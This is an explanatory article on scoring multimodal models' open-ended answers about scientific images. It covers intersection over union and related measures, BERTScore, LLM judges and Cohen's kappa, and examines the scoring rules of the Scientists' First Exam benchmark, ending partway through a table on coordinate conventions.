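# Scoring open-ended answers about scientific images: intersection over union, BERTScore and LLM judges

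## Why open-ended answers about scientific images are hard to mark

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Researchers now give such models images that scientists routinely use, such as spectra of stars, X-ray patterns of crystals, rainfall maps and drawings of molecules. To test how well a model reads them, someone has to write questions and mark the answers. Marking is easy when the answer is a letter from a list, but much harder when it is a rectangle around a ship, a temperature in kelvin or a paragraph about a weather front. Comparing the characters or words with those of a stored answer is then unreliable, because a good answer can differ in almost every character and a bad one by a single word.

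Three methods are commonly used to score answers like these. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two regions overlap. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by comparing their embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. An LLM judge is a second language model that grades the answer. *Scientists' First Exam* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of the same name (SFE) that uses all three.

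### From image to answer

A multimodal model usually cuts the image into small patches, and a component called the vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language model takes in those lists together with the words of the question and writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The output is all text, so a box the model "draws" is four written numbers, and a temperature it "measures" is a string of digits. A marker can't tell from those digits alone whether the model used the lines in the star's spectrum or a general impression of how hot stars tend to be.

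A model can fail to acquire the evidence, to integrate it or to reason from it to the final answer. *Sci-MMR* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over scientific figures, separates these failures. In one setting, models get only the figure captions, which measures how much of a score needs no image. In another, they get tools to crop and magnify parts of the figure.

Multiple choice removes most of this work. An astronomer estimating a temperature from a spectrum has no list of candidates, but a model given options can see what kind of thing to look for and how finely to distinguish it, and can reach the right answer by elimination or luck.

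One of SFE's own multiple-choice tasks illustrates the problem. The model is given two images of the same patch of sky and the difference between them, and must answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether a new event such as a supernova has occurred. In the English version, LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored highest, with 76.5 out of 100, although it had the second-lowest overall average of the 16 models tested. GPT-4o scored 0. Guessing at random between yes and no should score about 50, so an inability to interpret the images is, on its own, a poor explanation for a zero. It seems likelier that GPT-4o kept giving the same answer whatever the images showed, and similar behaviour could also explain LLaVA-OneVision's 76.5.

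Some multiple-choice questions also have several correct letters. If the key is A, B, D, F and the model picks only A, B, D, someone has to decide how much credit to give.

### What Scientists' First Exam contains

SFE has 830 questions in 66 tasks: 8 in astronomy, 19 in chemistry, 14 in Earth science, 14 in life science and 11 in materials science. In each discipline, Zhou and colleagues worked with two to five experts, who defined the tasks and identified suitable raw data. Experts also wrote the reference answers against which models' answers are scored. The team rendered the data (17 formats, including protein structure files) as images, provided every question in English and Chinese, and had experts cross-review the results. Each question has 2.3 images on average, and some have as many as 18.

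The questions also require different skills. 202 of them require only perceiving what is in the image, 503 require expert knowledge to interpret it, and 125 require comparing several images.

In the dataset, 284 questions are labelled multiple choice, 420 "exact match" and 126 open, but the labels don't always fit the questions. The sample question for one "exact match" task, on the function of a protein, has nine lettered options. The sample for one "multiple-choice" task, on global temperature records, has no options, and its reference answer is a paragraph.

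"Exact match" is the most misleading of the three. It normally means that a program compares the answer with the reference character by character, which would not suit much of SFE. One reference is a stellar temperature with nine decimal places. Others are molecules in SMILES, a notation that uses a line of symbols, and the same molecule usually has many valid SMILES strings. One chemistry task has sixteen separate numbers in a single answer, and a model that got fifteen right and rounded the last would be marked wrong.

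So a language model grades these questions too. The judge is GPT-4o, in a version that OpenAI released in November 2024. It receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns a whole number from 0 to 10, which Zhou and colleagues rescale to 0–100. It does this for multiple-choice, "exact match" and open questions alike. (GPT-4o is also one of the 16 models under test.)

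The exceptions are two remote-sensing tasks, which require the model to draw boxes around ships in radar images or cars in infrared images. The paper scores these with IoU and the execution success rate, which is the share of answers that follow the requested format and so can be read by a program. The paper describes using BERTScore alongside the judge for every task except these two, but the results tables include it only for the open questions.

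The headline average uses only the LLM judge's scores. It appears to weight the disciplines by their number of questions, because OpenAI's o3, the leading model in the paper, has a reported average of 34.08, but the plain mean of its five discipline scores is 38.6. Chemistry, which has the most tasks, lowers the average.

That 34.08 was the best result in the main experiment of 2025, but it has since been surpassed. The same paper reports 46.15 for Gemini-2.5-Pro in an extra run that allowed longer answers. In August 2025, *Intern-S1* (2025), the technical report of an open model for science, reported 44.3 for Intern-S1. In March 2026, the report on its successor, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), listed Gemini-3-Pro at 58.9, Kimi-K2.5 at 53.7, Intern-S1-Pro at 52.7, GPT-5.2 at 47.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B at 41.4.

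Better reading of images explains only part of the rise from 34 to 59, because the test settings also changed. Zhou and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens in the main experiment and set the temperature, which controls randomness in the wording, to 0. The configuration in *Intern-S1-Pro* allows 65,536 tokens at a temperature of 0.8. Still, 58.9 is well above the 46.15 that Gemini-2.5-Pro reached with 16,384 tokens, so much of the progress is probably real.

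Stronger models have come out since. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists results for Chartography, the company's test of reading specialised charts such as survival curves and contour maps. Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. These scores are on a different scale from SFE's, but they suggest that current models can read professional graphics often but not reliably.

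People who reuse SFE sometimes leave out the questions that are hard to mark. *SciOrch* (2026), which trains a system to coordinate several expert language models, takes extra examples from SFE but first filters it down to the English multiple-choice items, 281 by its count. This filter removes two thirds of the benchmark, including the tasks that look most like research.

### Four sample tasks

Four of SFE's tasks cover most of the awkward shapes that an answer can take.

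| Task | SFE's label | Reference answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around ships in a radar image | Exact match | A list of boxes, four coordinates each | IoU, execution success rate |
| Direct or indirect band gap | Open question | "VBM and CBM are located at same k-points, the material exhibits direct bandgap" | Judge, BERTScore |
| A star's temperature | Exact match | 5402.044921875 | Judge |
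| Three of five materials in a mixture | Open question | Ag₂O, BaTe and Ac₂CuIr | Judge, BERTScore |

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from radio echoes, so a ship typically appears as a bright patch on a darker sea, without crisp edges. The model must give the left, top, right and bottom edges of each bounding box as four numbers, on a scale where the top-left corner of the image is (0, 0) and the bottom-right corner is (1, 1). The infrared version of the task has a sample reference of [0.32, 0.15, 0.40, 0.30] for a car. An answer of [0.33, 0.15, 0.41, 0.30] differs from the reference in two of the four numbers but is still a usable box. With several ships in the image, the marker also has to decide which predicted box belongs to which ship, and how much to penalize a missed ship.

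The band-gap task depends on the fact that electrons in a crystal can have only certain ranges of energy, called bands. A band-structure plot shows these energies against the k-point, which stands for the electron's momentum in the crystal. In a semiconductor, the highest point of the filled bands is the valence band maximum (VBM), and the lowest point of the empty bands above them is the conduction band minimum (CBM). The band gap is the energy difference between these two points. It is direct if they lie at the same k-point and indirect otherwise. Direct-gap materials generally emit light far more efficiently, which matters for devices such as LEDs.

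Changing "direct" to "indirect" in a fluent answer reverses its conclusion but leaves nearly all the words the same. The sample reference also omits the k-point, which the instructions for this task require the model to name, so a marker who has only the reference can't tell a correct k-point from an invented one.

For the star, the model sees a plot of light intensity against wavelength and must give the surface temperature as a single number. An answer of 5,400 K is surely right, but 5,772 K, the temperature of the Sun, is harder to mark. It is 7% too high, and a model could give it without looking at the plot. Whether a 7% error is a near miss or a failure depends on what an astronomer needs the number for, and SFE sets no numerical tolerance, leaving the judge to apply "reasonable precision". This also makes the average scores hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best on the English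 version of the task, with 49 out of 100, which could mean that about half its temperatures were right or that most of them earned half marks.

The mixture task uses X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a characteristic pattern of peaks. The model gets the pattern of a mixture of three materials and the separate patterns of five candidates (Ag₂O, SnO₂, BaTe, BAs and Ac₂CuIr), and must say which three are present. Partial credit would reward guessing. Of the ten ways to pick three materials out of five, one is fully right, six include two of the right materials, and three include one. Every pick includes at least one because only two of the candidates are wrong. A marker who gave a third of the marks for each correct material would therefore give random guesses an average of 60 out of 100.

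No model in the 2025 paper scored above 36 on the English version. Either GPT-4o gave much less than proportional credit, the models did worse than guessing, or many of their answers did not name three materials, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. SFE's average is supposed to measure how well a model perceives, understands and compares scientific images. If a model earns marks for sounding like a physicist, or for guessing the Sun's temperature, those marks make the average less valid.

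Errors in the reference answers also make scores less valid. One materials task asks the model to estimate the size of the crystal grains in a sample, and the example reference answer is 0.1 nanometres. That is roughly the width of a single atom, which is too small for a crystal. A model that did the physics correctly would lose marks against this reference, however carefully the judge compared the two answers.

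Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same score. It doesn't guarantee validity, since a judge that gave every answer a 5 would be perfectly reliable but wouldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Zhou and colleagues ran each experiment once unless they note otherwise, so their main tables have no error bars.

In a side experiment in the paper, the researchers let models answer each question up to six times and counted the best answer. The leading proprietary model's score rose from 30.56 with one attempt to 37.75 with six, while an open-weight model's rose only from 26.09 to 27.33. Both increases show that grades varied between attempts. Zhou and colleagues read the larger gain as a sign of the model's potential for further training. Part of it could also be noise in the grading, since taking the best of six grades favors answers that were graded too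 generously as well as answers that were better.

The most direct way to test a judge's validity is to have experts grade the same answers and compare the grades. Zhou and colleagues report no such comparison for GPT-4o on SFE, which is a serious omission because the benchmark's headline number consists entirely of GPT-4o's grades.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose an expert and an LLM judge each mark the same 100 answers as acceptable or not. The expert accepts 20 answers and the judge accepts 15, including 10 that the expert also accepts.

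| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Expert rejects | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 10 + 75 = 85 answers, so the raw agreement, written $p_o$ for "observed", is 0.85. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most of the answers are bad, and two graders who both reject nearly everything will agree most of the time even without reading them.

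Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. First work out how often the two would agree by chance if each kept their own rate of acceptance but handed out verdicts at random. Both would accept with probability 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, and both would reject with probability 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. The chance agreement $p_e$ is the sum, 0.71. Kappa is then the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was available beyond chance:

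$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.71}{1 - 0.71} = \frac{0.14}{0.29} \approx 0.48$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. This judge's kappa is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A judge that rejected all 100 answers would agree with the expert 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

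The correction matters most on hard benchmarks, where many answers are wrong. The same judge accepts half of the good answers and about 6% of the bad ones. If it marks 100 answers from a stronger model, half of them good, it accepts 25 of the 50 good answers and about 3 of the 50 bad ones. Raw agreement drops from 0.85 to 0.72, as if the judge had got much worse, while kappa drops only from 0.48 to 0.44.

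The table, unlike kappa, shows that the judge is stricter than the expert. The judge rejects 10 answers that the expert accepts and accepts 5 that the expert rejects. These errors partly cancel in the average, so the expert would report a score of 20% and the judge 15%, a gap of only 5 points, although they disagree about 15 answers. A judge can therefore be acceptable for estimating an overall score but still be unreliable on individual answers.

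SFE's judge grades answers from 0 to 10, so calculating its kappa would require a cut-off, say 6 and above for "acceptable", and the result would depend on that choice. Weighted kappa instead keeps the full scale and treats a 7 against an 8 as a much smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 10.

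## Intersection over union: measuring the overlap of regions and sets

Intersection over union is the size of what two sets share, divided by the size of everything that at least one of them covers. For sets $A$ and $B$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The bars stand for size, which is area for regions of an image and the number of items for lists. IoU is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they share nothing, and it is the same whichever set is the reference answer.

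The American geologist Grove Karl Gilbert used this ratio in 1884 to check tornado forecasts. He divided the number of correct tornado forecasts by the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast, occurred or both. The Swiss botanist Paul Jaccard arrived at the ratio independently around 1901 while comparing the plant species of different Alpine areas, and statisticians still call it the Jaccard index.

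Both men needed a measure that ignores joint absences. Most days have neither a tornado nor a forecast of one, so a forecaster who never predicts tornadoes is right nearly every day. Boxes in an image raise the same problem. If a ship's true box covers 4% of a radar image and the model draws a box of the same size that doesn't overlap it, 92% of the image lies outside both boxes and would count as agreement, but their IoU is 0.

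### Computing the overlap of two boxes

SFE writes a bounding box as $[x_{min}, y_{min}, x_{max}, y_{max}]$, in fractions of the image's width and height. Suppose a ship's true box is [0.40, 0.40, 0.60, 0.60], a square with sides of 0.2, and the model answers [0.45, 0.45, 0.65, 0.65]. The answer is the right size but 0.05 too far right and 0.05 too far down.

1. The overlap starts at the larger of the two left edges, 0.45, and ends at the smaller of the two right edges, 0.60. It is 0.15 wide.
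2. The top and bottom edges give a height of 0.15 in the same way.
3. The area of the overlap is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225.
4. Each box has an area of 0.04. Their sum, 0.08, counts the overlap twice, so the union is 0.08 − 0.0225 = 0.0575.
5. The IoU is 0.0225 / 0.0575 = 0.39.

If the boxes don't meet, step 1 or step 2 gives a negative length, which the program has to replace with 0 before multiplying the lengths. Otherwise, two boxes that are separated both horizontally and vertically would have two negative lengths, whose product would be a positive "overlap".

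The answer covers 56% of the true box but scores only 0.39 because a misplaced box lowers the score in two ways. It misses part of the ship, which reduces the overlap, and it takes in empty sea, which enlarges the union.

The same shift does more damage to a small object than to a large one. For a square of side $s$, shifted by $d$ in both directions (with $d$ no larger than $s$), the five steps reduce to

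$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{(s-d)^2}{2s^2-(s-d)^2}$$

With $d$ = 0.05, this gives:

| Side of the box | Share of the image | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16% | 0.1225 | 0.1975 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.0225 | 0.0575 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.0025 | 0.0175 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |

In the last row, the two boxes touch only at a corner. The IoU depends on the shift as a fraction of the side. For an IoU of at least 0.5, the shift in both directions has to stay below about 18% of the side. In an image 1,000 pixels wide and high, that allows an error of 73 pixels for the largest box in the table and 9 pixels for the smallest.

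An average IoU therefore depends on how large the objects are as well as on how well the model finds them. With the same error in pixels, a model could score much lower on a satellite image of a whole harbour than on a close-up of one ship. One remedy is to report results separately by object size. MedVision, a benchmark on medical scans, has a function for this in its scoring module, *parse_utils*. The function groups results by the ratio of the box's area to the image's area.

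Rounding coordinates can affect the IoU for very small objects. The sample reference for SFE's infrared task, [0.32, 0.15, 0.40, 0.30], is given to two decimal places. The car it marks is fairly large, so an answer that is 0.01 too far to the right still gets an IoU of 0.78. But rounding to two decimal places can move an edge by up to 0.005. For a car only 0.03 wide and 0.03 high, that could shift the reference enough for a perfect answer to score just 0.53.

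### Other ways to score one box

The Dice coefficient is the measure most likely to be confused with IoU. It divides twice the overlap by the sum of the two sizes:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1+\mathrm{IoU}}$$

The second form follows because $|A|+|B|$ counts the overlap twice, so it equals the union plus the overlap. For the ship above, Dice is 0.045 / 0.08 = 0.56, while IoU is 0.39. Dice is higher than IoU except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. Papers on medical imaging often report Dice, and a Dice of 0.80 in one of them represents the same degree of overlap as an IoU of 0.67 elsewhere.

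For any single object, Dice and IoU rank answers the same way, but their averages over several objects can rank models differently. Suppose one model gets an IoU of 0.5 on each of two images and another gets 1.0 and 0.05. The second model has the higher mean IoU (0.525 to 0.5), but the first has the higher mean Dice (0.67 to 0.55), because Dice exceeds IoU by the most at middling overlaps.

Neither measure shows what kind of error the model made. A box with sides of 0.32, centred on the ship and much too big, also has an IoU of 0.39. Precision and recall distinguish this box from the shifted one. Precision is the share of the predicted box that lies inside the true one, and recall is the share of the true box that the prediction covers. The shifted box has 0.56 for both, while the oversized box has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.39. MedVision computes both alongside IoU and Dice. The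 difference can matter, since a doctor looking for a tumour would probably prefer a box that is too large to one that cuts off half the tumour.

Many benchmarks count an answer as correct if its IoU is above a threshold, and report the share of correct answers. *MM1.5* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of multimodal models from Apple, uses a threshold of 0.5 for several tests in which the model has to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. Such scores are easy to interpret ("the model found the object in 80% of images"), and a very poor box lowers them no more than any other miss. The threshold also discards information, since a box with an IoU of 0.51 counts as much as a perfect one. With the shift of 0.05 described above, the object with sides of 0.4 counts as found and the one with sides of 0.2 as missed, although the model's error was the same.

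Where a pass mark discards differences among good boxes, plain IoU has no way to distinguish among boxes that miss completely. The box with sides of 0.05 that touched its target at a corner scored 0, and so would a box on the other side of the image. Generalized IoU separates them. It takes the smallest box $C$ that encloses both the true box and the predicted one, and subtracts the share of $C$ that neither of them fills:

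$$\mathrm{GIoU} = \mathrm{IoU} - \frac{|C| - |A\cup B|}{|C|}$$

For the boxes that touch at a corner, $C$ has sides of 0.10 and an area of 0.01, and the two boxes fill half of it, so the generalized IoU is −0.5. If the prediction is 0.5 away both horizontally and vertically, $C$ is nearly all empty and the score drops to −0.98. Scores range from just above −1 to 1. Developers use generalized IoU mainly in training, because it shows whether a model that missed completely gets closer on its next attempt. It is harder to interpret as a final grade, since losing half a point for empty space has no obvious meaning to a user.

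Boundary IoU applies to outlines drawn pixel by pixel, such as the edge of a cell or a glacier. Ordinary IoU is insensitive to small errors at the edge of a large object because most of the object's area is in its interior. If a square object is 100 pixels wide and the predicted region lies one pixel inside it on every side, the IoU is 98² / 100² = 0.96. Boundary IoU keeps only a thin band along the inside of each outline and computes the IoU of the two bands. If the bands are two pixels thick, they share 388 pixels out of a union of 1,164, so the boundary IoU is 0.33. This makes it a better measure than ordinary IoU when a biologist wants the exact shape of a cell, but a worse one when they only want to know where the cell is. It doesn't apply to SFE, whose two tasks of this kind require only boxes.

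### Several objects in one image

Most of the difficulty in scoring boxes comes from images with more than one object. Evaluators have to decide how to match predicted boxes to objects, how much to penalize a missed object and how much to penalize a surplus box. These choices are separate, and readers can't infer any of them from the name "IoU".

Suppose a radar image contains two ships, A at [0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.30] and B at [0.60, 0.60, 0.80, 0.80]. The model draws three boxes:

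- P is the box for ship A, shifted by 0.05 in both directions, so its IoU with A is 0.39.
- Q matches ship B exactly.
- R lies on empty sea at [0.10, 0.70, 0.30, 0.90].

Pairing P with A and Q with B is clearly right here, but the score still depends on how R is treated and whether P counts as a hit.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the true ships, ignoring surplus boxes | (0.39 + 1) / 2 | 0.70 |
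| Average over all pairs and surplus boxes | (0.39 + 1 + 0) / 3 | 0.46 |
| Pool all boxes into one region for each side | 0.0625 / 0.1375 | 0.45 |
| Count pairs with an IoU above 0.5, then take the IoU of the two lists | 1 / (2 + 3 − 1) | 0.25 |

So a paper could report anything from 0.25 to 0.70 for this answer and call it IoU.

Pooling is the only one of these rules that needs no pairing. It treats all the true boxes as one region and all the predicted boxes as another, and computes a single IoU for the two. This is reasonable for flooding or sea ice, where the number of separate pieces hardly matters. For ships it can be very misleading, because large objects contribute most of the area. If an image has one ship with sides of 0.4 and one with sides of 0.05, a model that boxes the large ship perfectly and misses the small one gets a pooled IoU of 0.98, while the average over the two ships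 is 0.50.

The description of the metrics in *Scientists' First Exam* doesn't cover any of this, although its prompt for the box tasks allows for several boxes, separated by semicolons inside one pair of square brackets. The rule is in the benchmark's scoring program, which averages over the true objects and ignores surplus boxes. It works as follows. The program goes through the predicted boxes in the order in which the model wrote them. It pairs each one with whichever true box it overlaps most, among those that are still free. When every true box has a partner, the program stops. It then adds up the IoUs and divides by the number of true boxes, so a missed ship contributes 0. (An answer that the program can't read as boxes gets no IoU at all and drops out of the average.)

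This procedure has a flaw. A predicted box that overlaps nothing still takes a partner, and then that partner is no longer available to a better box. The score of the answer above therefore depends on the order in which the model lists its three boxes:

| Order of the boxes | What the program pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | P with A, Q with B | 0.70 |
| R, Q, P | R with A, Q with B | 0.50 |
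| P, R, Q | P with A, R with B | 0.20 |
| R, P, Q | R with A, P with B | 0 |

In the last row, R doesn't overlap either ship, so the program matches it to A, the first ship on the reference list. That leaves B for P, which doesn't overlap it. Both ships are now matched, so the program stops before it reaches Q, the perfect box. The same three rectangles can therefore score 70% or 0, depending on their order.

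Even without stray boxes, going through the list in order can produce a poor pairing when objects lie close together. Suppose two ships are moored end to end, with boxes of the same height. Ship A runs from 0.10 to 0.30 across the image and ship B from 0.30 to 0.50. The model's first box runs from 0.21 to 0.41, slightly closer to B than to A, and its second box matches B exactly. The program pairs the first box with B, for an IoU of 0.38, which leaves the second with A, for an IoU of 0. The average is 0.19. The opposite pairing would give 0.29 and 1, an average of 0.65. Standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm find the pairing with the highest total whatever the order, and they run almost instantly on a handful of boxes. SFE would be a better benchmark if its program used such a method.

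One advantage of the rule is that a model can't raise its score by covering the image with dozens of guesses, because the program stops once it has used up the true boxes. But the program doesn't penalize surplus boxes at the end of the list, so a model that reports ten ships where there are two can get full marks, as long as the two real ones come first. This is odd because, according to *Scientists' First Exam*, the task requires a model to count the objects before it locates them.

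The program can also report the share of questions with an IoU above 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In a run over the whole benchmark, these shares would be far too low, because the program counts every question that doesn't ask for boxes as a failure. The paper's results don't include these shares.

According to the dataset page of *Scientists' First Exam* (SFE), the benchmark's own evaluations used lmms-eval, an open framework for testing multimodal models, and a second framework, VLMEvalKit, added SFE in July 2025. IoU results from the two frameworks are comparable only if both pair predicted boxes with reference boxes in the same way.

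One of the tests in *MM1.5* uses photographs from the Flickr30K collection, in which a phrase such as "two men" can refer to several boxes. Zhang and colleagues score it by the "any" protocol, which counts a predicted box as right if its IoU with any of the true boxes exceeds 0.5. A model that finds only one of the two men therefore gets full credit. This is fine for testing whether a model connects words with places, but it would not work for counting ships.

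Average precision is the usual score for specialised object detectors, which output boxes directly instead of writing them as text. The detector must give each box a confidence. The scorer goes through the boxes from most to least confident, marking each as a hit if its IoU with a still-unmatched object is above some threshold. At each hit, the scorer records the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are hits. In the simplest version, average precision is the sum of those values divided by the number of true objects. Suppose there are two ships and the detector's three boxes, in order of confidence, are a hit, a miss and a hit. The precision is 1 at the first hit and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. If the miss had come last, the average precision would have been 1.

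COCO, a widely used detection benchmark, computes average precision at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and takes the mean, so tighter boxes score higher. Unlike IoU alone, average precision penalizes false alarms and rewards a model for giving doubtful boxes lower confidence. A multimodal model that writes four numbers per ship normally gives no confidence value, so its answers can't be scored this way unless the prompt asks for one.

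### Overlap between lists of answers

IoU works just as well on lists. For example, SFE's mixture task has three correct materials (Ag₂O, BaTe and Ac₂CuIr) among five candidates. If a model answers Ag₂O, BaTe and SnO₂, its list and the correct list share two materials and contain four distinct materials in total, so the IoU is 2/4 = 0.5. SFE doesn't use IoU for this task, but it would be a natural choice because it gives partial credit by a fixed rule.

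The partial credit is generous to guessers, however. The ten possible guesses of three materials score as follows:

| Right materials in the guess | Number of guesses | IoU of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0.6 |
| All | 10 | | 4.6 |

A model that picks three materials at random therefore scores 0.46 on average, which is close to the 0.5 for getting two out of three right. It would average 0.60 if each correct material earned a third of the marks, which is the same as Dice for lists of equal length. After correcting for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa, an answer with two correct materials scores (0.5 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.07, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

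A model that guesses scores even higher if it names more than the three materials it was asked for. The expected IoU is 0.20 for one material picked at random, 0.35 for two, 0.46 for three and 0.54 for four. A model that names all five candidates is guaranteed 3/5 = 0.60 without looking at the pattern.

This happens because three of the five candidates are right. Adding a right item to a list raises the overlap by one and leaves the union unchanged, while adding a wrong one raises only the union. Some algebra shows that an extra item raises the expected IoU whenever its chance of being right is greater than

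$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cap B|+|A\cup B|+1}$$

where the sizes are those before the addition. Since the overlap is never larger than the union, this is always below one half. A model that wants the highest IoU should therefore add any item that is at least as likely to be right as wrong, and often some less likely ones too. For the mixture task, a marker could close the loophole by giving no credit to any answer that doesn't name exactly three materials. The chance level would still be 0.46.

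Answers are harder to guess when a question doesn't list candidates. In *M3-VQA*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) use set IoU to score a benchmark of 13,125 questions, many with several right answers, about people, animals, buildings, brands and other things in pictures. They chose set IoU partly because wrong extra answers can lower the score, whereas some earlier scoring methods reward a long answer for containing the right words somewhere. Their argument holds much better here than it would for the mixture task, because a random addition is almost certainly wrong when there are no candidates to choose from.

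Partial credit helps a model even when it isn't given the image. When Ma and colleagues gave seven models only the text of the questions, the average score was 15.6%, against 24.5% for the normal version. (One of the seven, a text-only model, got a written description in place of the image.) They attribute the 15.6% partly to the credit IoU gives for incomplete answers, along with lucky guesses and questions whose wording names some of the things they ask about.

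Comparing lists of words, unlike comparing boxes, requires deciding when two items are the same. For example, "USA" and "United States" should match. Ma and colleagues take alternative names from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and accept an item if it is identical to any of them. For dates, they allow an error of one year. They then pair predicted items with reference items one to one, so that a model can't get credit twice for giving the same answer under two names.

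In their worked example, the reference has three answers. The first can be named a1, a2 or a3, the second b1 or b2, and the third only c1. The model predicts a1, b4, a3 and d1. Both a1 and a3 name the first answer, so only one of them can count, and b4 and d1 match nothing. With one match, four predictions and three references, the IoU is 1 / (4 + 3 − 1) = 0.17. A faster version of their program skips the pairing and counts every predicted name that appears anywhere in the reference. Here it would count two matches and give 2 / (4 + 3 − 2) = 0.40. Such repeats are rare in practice, and the two versions differed by less than 0.2% in their tests.

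Ma and colleagues also asked an expert to judge whether each of 200 answers sampled from their experiments was correct. The IoU score matched the expert's judgment in 95% of cases. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is roughly 91% to 97%.

This is more validation than SFE offers for any of its scores, but Ma and colleagues don't explain when a fractional IoU, such as 0.5, counts as agreeing with the expert. They also don't report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, even though chance agreement is high on this benchmark because most answers are wrong. Still, if the metric and the expert each accepted a quarter of the answers, 95% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.87, which is high. The reference answers may be a bigger source of error than the metric. In a separate check of 200 questions, experts who worked out the answers themselves matched the reference answers only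 93% of the time.

The 95% figure is also weak evidence about boxes, because the expert mainly tested whether matching names is a good substitute for reading the answer. Matching names works for celebrities and landmarks because Wikidata already lists their other names. In chemistry, a program that knows only the formula Ag₂O would reject "silver(I) oxide", which is the same compound, so someone would have to supply the accepted names for every material before set IoU could replace the judge on the mixture task.

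## What an overlap score shows about a scientific image

A program can compute intersection over union (IoU) almost instantly, and anyone who reruns it on the same answers gets the same score. Confident prose around the box doesn't raise the score. Dukre, Kolli and colleagues (2026) used IoU in *Think Before You Locate* to score more than twenty models on the 9,630 questions of MedSG-Bench, in which a model compares several medical images and draws a box around, for example, a new nodule. With that many questions, they could measure one training method's gain of 3.56 points to within half a point either way. They also used IoU during training, to score eight answers to every prompt and reward the better ones.

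A high IoU is usually strong evidence that the model found the object. The car in SFE's infrared sample fills 1.2% of the image, so a random box would almost never reach an IoU of 0.5 with it.

In MedSG-Bench's object-tracking task, the question gives a box around a structure in one image and asks for a box around the same structure in another. Structures often move little between adjacent slices of a scan, so a model can score well by repeating the box in the question. Dukre and colleagues found that a small version of the Qwen3.5 model got most of its tracking score this way.

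A low IoU is much harder to interpret. The model may have failed to detect the object, or it may have detected it but written the coordinates in the wrong order or reached its token limit before writing them.

### The box results in Scientists' First Exam

The models in *Scientists' First Exam* were very bad at drawing bounding boxes, with a mean IoU of 4.26 out of 100 on the English questions.

| Model | IoU, English | IoU, Chinese | Judge average, English |
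|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.49 | 15.37 | 24.17 |
| Grok-2-Vision | 6.11 | 8.30 | 24.97 |
| o3 | 5.17 | 5.94 | 34.08 |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 2.19 | 11.84 | 28.79 |
| o1 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 32.19 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | none | none | 8.04 |
| Mean of all models | 4.26 | 4.25 | 26.15 |

The two kinds of score rank the models very differently. Qwen2.5-VL has by far the highest IoU but comes twelfth of 16 on the judge's average. The two models with the best judge averages, o3 and o1, have IoUs of 5.17 and 0.77. Without Qwen2.5-VL, the mean IoU would be 2.8. (The mean leaves out Gemini-2.5-Pro, which has no IoU, instead of counting it as 0.)

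A model that always answered [0, 0, 1, 1], a box around the whole image, would score 1.2 on the sample car. Five of the 15 models averaged less than that, although the comparison is rough because other objects in the test may be larger or smaller than the car.

The scores also come from very few questions. The published averages are consistent with the judge grading 817 of the 830 questions, which leaves 13 for the two box tasks combined. If all 13 answers are readable, one perfect answer adds 7.7 points to a model's score. The mean of 4.26 is then equivalent to about half a perfect answer per model, and Qwen2.5-VL's 24.49 to about three.

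That makes most of the differences in the table meaningless. If Qwen2.5-VL's scores on single questions had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for IoU, the 95% confidence interval around its average would run from about 6 to 43. Its lead is probably real, since it also came first in Chinese, though on the same images. The differences between o3, GPT-4.1 (5.19) and InternVL-3 (5.25) are noise.

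Doubao's IoU is more than five times as high in Chinese as in English, though the images are the same. A model that can find a ship when asked in Chinese can presumably see it when asked in English. One perfect answer would account for nearly all of the gap, so it could be chance. But it could also mean that the model followed the instructions for writing a box better in Chinese.

### Coordinate conventions

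Models learn to write boxes in different ways. Some use pixels, others use fractions of the image's width and height, and others use whole numbers from 0 to 100 or 0 to 1,000. Most put the horizontal coordinate first, but some put the vertical one first. Suppose an image is 640 pixels wide and high, and an object extends from pixel 32 to pixel 320 in both directions. *ExpVG* (2025), a study of how to train models to locate objects, uses this box to illustrate several conventions. The table shows what each would score if the scoring program expected thousandths of the image:

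| Convention | The same box | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Thousandths of the image | [50, 50, 500, 500] | 1 |
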